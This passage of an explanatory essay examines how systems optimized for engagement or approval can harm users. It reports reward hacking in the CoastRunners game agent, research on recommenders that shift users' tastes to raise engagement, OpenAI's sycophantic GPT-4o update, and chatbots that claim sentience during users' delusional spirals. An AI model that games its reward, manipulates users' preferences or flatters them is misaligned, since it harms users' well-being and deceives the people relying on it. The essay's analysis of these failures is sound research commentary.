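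A smaller independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), found much the same. It followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, and more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that between 15% and 19% of adolescents said they used a fake account. Daily use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

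With so few children leaving, effects on mental health would be very hard to detect. Suppose giving up an account improves a child's mental health by 0.1 standard deviations, and the law leads one child in ten to do so. If nobody else benefits, the average improvement is 0.01 standard deviations, far too small to detect in the follow-up survey of 803 children. The survey also had no comparison group of children not covered by the law. The evaluators plan further surveys at six months, one year and two years, but we could learn little about social media itself from a finding of no improvement unless many more children had stopped using it by then.

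## What does the case show about noticing a badly chosen objective in other AI systems?

AI researchers cite recommenders as an example of a general problem. Engineers train many AI systems to increase a number, called a reward, that stands in for what the engineers want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that no reward can include and correctly weight everything that matters (Quanta Magazine, 2020). If he is right, it matters a lot how soon people notice that a system is increasing its reward at the expense of something else.

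People sometimes notice a badly chosen objective at once. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an AI agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

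Anyone who watched a single game could see that the agent was failing to race. Facebook's ranking score rose when relatives argued in the comments, but any damage was to their opinions of each other, or to what a political party decided to post the next month. The score did not measure these harms, which affected users and publishers over months.

### The claim that recommenders learn to change people

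Russell made a stronger claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021), he wrote that the way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. He thought people with extreme political views were easier to predict, so the algorithm would push users toward the extremes.

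In Russell's account, a recommender system gains from showing people quarrels partly because someone who has read a month of them will be easier to predict next month. The usual complaint about engagement ranking covers only the immediate gain, which is that people will comment on a quarrel today.

A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by changing its audience so that the clicks are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how a system might come to do the second. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. In a recommender, users' interests may change, or the users who are hardest to predict may leave.

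Whether a system learns to exploit such changes depends on how engineers train it. The researchers demonstrated this with a small game in which a program either cooperates or defects in each round. Its reward depends on that choice and on its own previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A program that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is like changing a user because the program gives up something now to make later rounds easier.

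A program trained to care only about the current round should keep defecting, and with simple training methods nearly all did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side and the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate did better in later rounds, so they survived and spread. Programs in large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learned only from its current reward. Q-learning, another common method, led to mostly cooperative behaviour in three of five runs without this selection.

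Longer tests could help a company notice harm. But if the company tests many rankings and keeps the ones with the most engagement months later, it also selects for delayed effects on engagement. If engagement is its only measure, it could favour rankings that change people.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Users became more interested in whatever topic the site had just put at the top, and those who disliked the top article visited less. With population-based training, predictions improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The researchers had built these reactions into the simulated users, so the experiment shows that a training method can speed up such changes, not that real readers react this way. Constantly moving each program to a different environment, so that it could not benefit from its own influence, had worked in the small game but did not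 work well on the simulated news site.

### A simulation of changing tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near the same point. Users chose more consistently at two other points, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting their tastes there.

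The researchers compared a "myopic" recommender, which considers only the response to its next recommendation, with one trained to maximize engagement over the long term. They judged each by users' tastes at the time, which is what engagement measures, and also by their initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations. The difference matters when a user who would once have rated conspiracy videos 1 out of 10 now rates them 9, because an engagement metric counts each of those videos as a 9.

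| Tastes used to judge the recommendations | Myopic | Long-term | Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by users' original tastes. A company that looked only at engagement would choose it. Adding the penalty cut its engagement by 30% and greatly improved the other two scores. The myopic recommender pulled users in the same direction, though less strongly, so a system can change people without planning ahead.

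Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where a long-term system would act on its incentive to shift tastes, and they warn that real platforms may not work this way. They write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

### What researchers have seen on real platforms

One reply to zdgroff's post offers a simpler explanation for extreme recommendations. People click on extreme political content, so the system shows them more of it, and this may make them more extreme. The system would do this even if its users never became easier to predict. zdgroff also doubted that training could detect the benefit of a slightly more predictable user, because the clicks a video gets today affect the reward much more.

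The same commenter suggested an experiment to distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would let a recommender choose between an item that many people click on and one that fewer people click on but that polarizes those who do. A system that optimizes only for immediate clicks would always choose the first, while one that had learned to change its users might sometimes choose the second. The commenter did not know whether anyone could run such a test.

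Russell's claim may fit some newer recommender systems better than the ones critics blamed for the politics of the 2010s. The YouTube model that engineers described in 2016 predicted the watch time from a single suggestion, so it was closer to Carroll's myopic recommender than to the long-term one. Carroll and colleagues cite later work at YouTube and Meta that used reinforcement learning, which can take delayed rewards into account.

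| Claim | In simulations | On real platforms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations change what people later choose or see | Assumed from the start | X's ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, which changed their later feeds |
| Some training methods make a system exploit such changes | Demonstrated | Not measured as of 2022, according to Carroll and colleagues |
| Recommenders made people extreme because extreme people are predictable | Not tested with real political views | No direct evidence |

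The evidence is mixed even for weaker claims. In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) conclude this about filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes, and note that researchers keep defining the terms differently.

### How far the comparison holds

Facebook's history supports part of the analogy with other AI systems. The metrics that managers watched improved while the harms went largely unmeasured, and by the time staff had a remedy, the company depended on those metrics. An AI developer could end up in the same position if its revenue came to depend on a system with a flawed reward.

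However, Facebook's staff saw signs of trouble within months, and much of the delay came after they had proposed changes. Nothing in the ranking system was hidden from employees, who had chosen the weights, could read them, and changed them when managers agreed. An AI system that behaved well only during tests would be much harder to catch, and we can learn little about how to do it from the history of recommenders.

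The failure may have more to do with corporate incentives than with difficulty detecting the harms. *What's Right and What's Wrong with Optimizing for Engagement* (2022), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, introduces an essay on why companies optimize for engagement despite known harms and why they will probably continue. But even a company that cared only about its users could choose a bad objective, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

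In the Facebook case, incentives best explain why managers limited the changes that staff proposed. Poor measurement explains why staff could not show how large the harm was, which made their warnings easier to discount.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

Chatbots are a newer comparison, because companies tune them partly on users' approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. The model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

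OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by having them write responses, scoring each response with a mix of reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

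OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation syndicated in Khaleej Times, reports that employees said people in the test were also more likely to come back every day. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

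| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24th | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25th | Finished the release |
| Sunday 27th | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28th | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI reversed the update within a week, while Facebook took almost 33 months to stop rewarding angry reactions. Flattery is easier to notice than a change in publishers' incentives, because anyone can recognize it in a single reply. OpenAI could also go back to a recent version, and its business hadn't yet adapted to the new one. But its A/B test had failed in much the same way as the tests on social media, because it measured whether people liked the product and not how it affected them.

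### Harms that took longer to appear

The rollback did not solve the whole problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that executives had received a wave of strange emails in March, before the update, from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

That same month, OpenAI and researchers at MIT published a study of ChatGPT's effects on well-being. They had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, though their problems may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The company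 adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. For example, ChatGPT might direct a suicidal user to a hotline at first but give a dangerous answer many messages later. A test that examines one reply at a time would miss this. The company also wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks.

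OpenAI was still working on the problem more than a year after the rollback. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which OpenAI published in May, describes short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one conversation into another. In the company's tests of long conversations, changes to the model improved its rate of safe responses by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI does not give the rates themselves, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model still fails.

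In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 people who, by their own or their families' accounts, had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to last much longer after either side expressed romantic interest. Such messages may prolong conversations, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to send them. Because the researchers chose cases of harm and had no comparison group, the study cannot show how common delusional spirals are or whether sycophancy caused them.

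OpenAI also faced commercial pressure. The Decoder reports that its product head declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025, with a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. Too few users felt an emotional connection with the newer GPT-5, and OpenAI gave it a warmer tone and stricter safeguards. When the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, users attached to the model protested, according to Fortune (2026). Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, but that could be about 100,000 people.

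### Approval, return visits and well-being

Experiments published in 2026 suggest why a chatbot company might keep making this mistake. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarizes a study of 2,405 people by Myra Cheng and colleagues in *Science*. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were surer that they were right and less willing to apologize, but they trusted the chatbot more and wanted to use it again. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a 438-person experiment by Hall and Hart, in which people enjoyed an agreeable chatbot more than a challenging one but felt they learned more from the challenging one. A popular chatbot with its default settings had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

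In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tested different rewards for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their employer, Slingshot AI. They used simulated users to predict how each reward would change people's behaviour. The figures below are changes from a baseline, in percentage points except in the last column.

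| What the reward favoured | Predicted return rate | Users agreeing with the chatbot | Users expressing distress | Words per user message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User agreement alone | +1.47 | +8.59 | −2.91 | −2.40 |
| Longer user messages alone | −1.08 | −4.60 | +2.40 | +3.21 |
| A mix of 26 signals | +1.54 | +1.25 | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Rewarding agreement alone produced 95% of the mixed reward's gain in predicted return visits. It also reduced expressions of distress, which a company might take for an improvement in users' mental health. Zhu and colleagues think the simulated users were confiding less, since their messages became shorter. A company that monitored both engagement and distress could therefore miss the problem. The 95% figure is only suggestive, because the researchers trust their predictions to rank the rewards but not to measure how much they differ.

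They then trained a model on the mixed reward and compared it with the existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 real users in each group. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned after a week rose by 2.60. Users also expressed more positive feelings and more insight into their problems. But the test did not measure whether they became less depressed, so the extra visits could reflect either benefit or dependence. The researchers were more cautious than Facebook was in 2018, and chose not to test the narrower rewards on real users because those rewards might have encouraged rumination or discouraged people from confiding.

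Evidence about longer use is less clear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. People who used chatbots intensively at the start of the study tended to still do so at the follow-up. But this was a survey, and people who were already losing touch with friends may have turned to chatbots for company. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds between people and chatbots or robots, but not enough evidence to call these bonds true attachment or a behavioural addiction.
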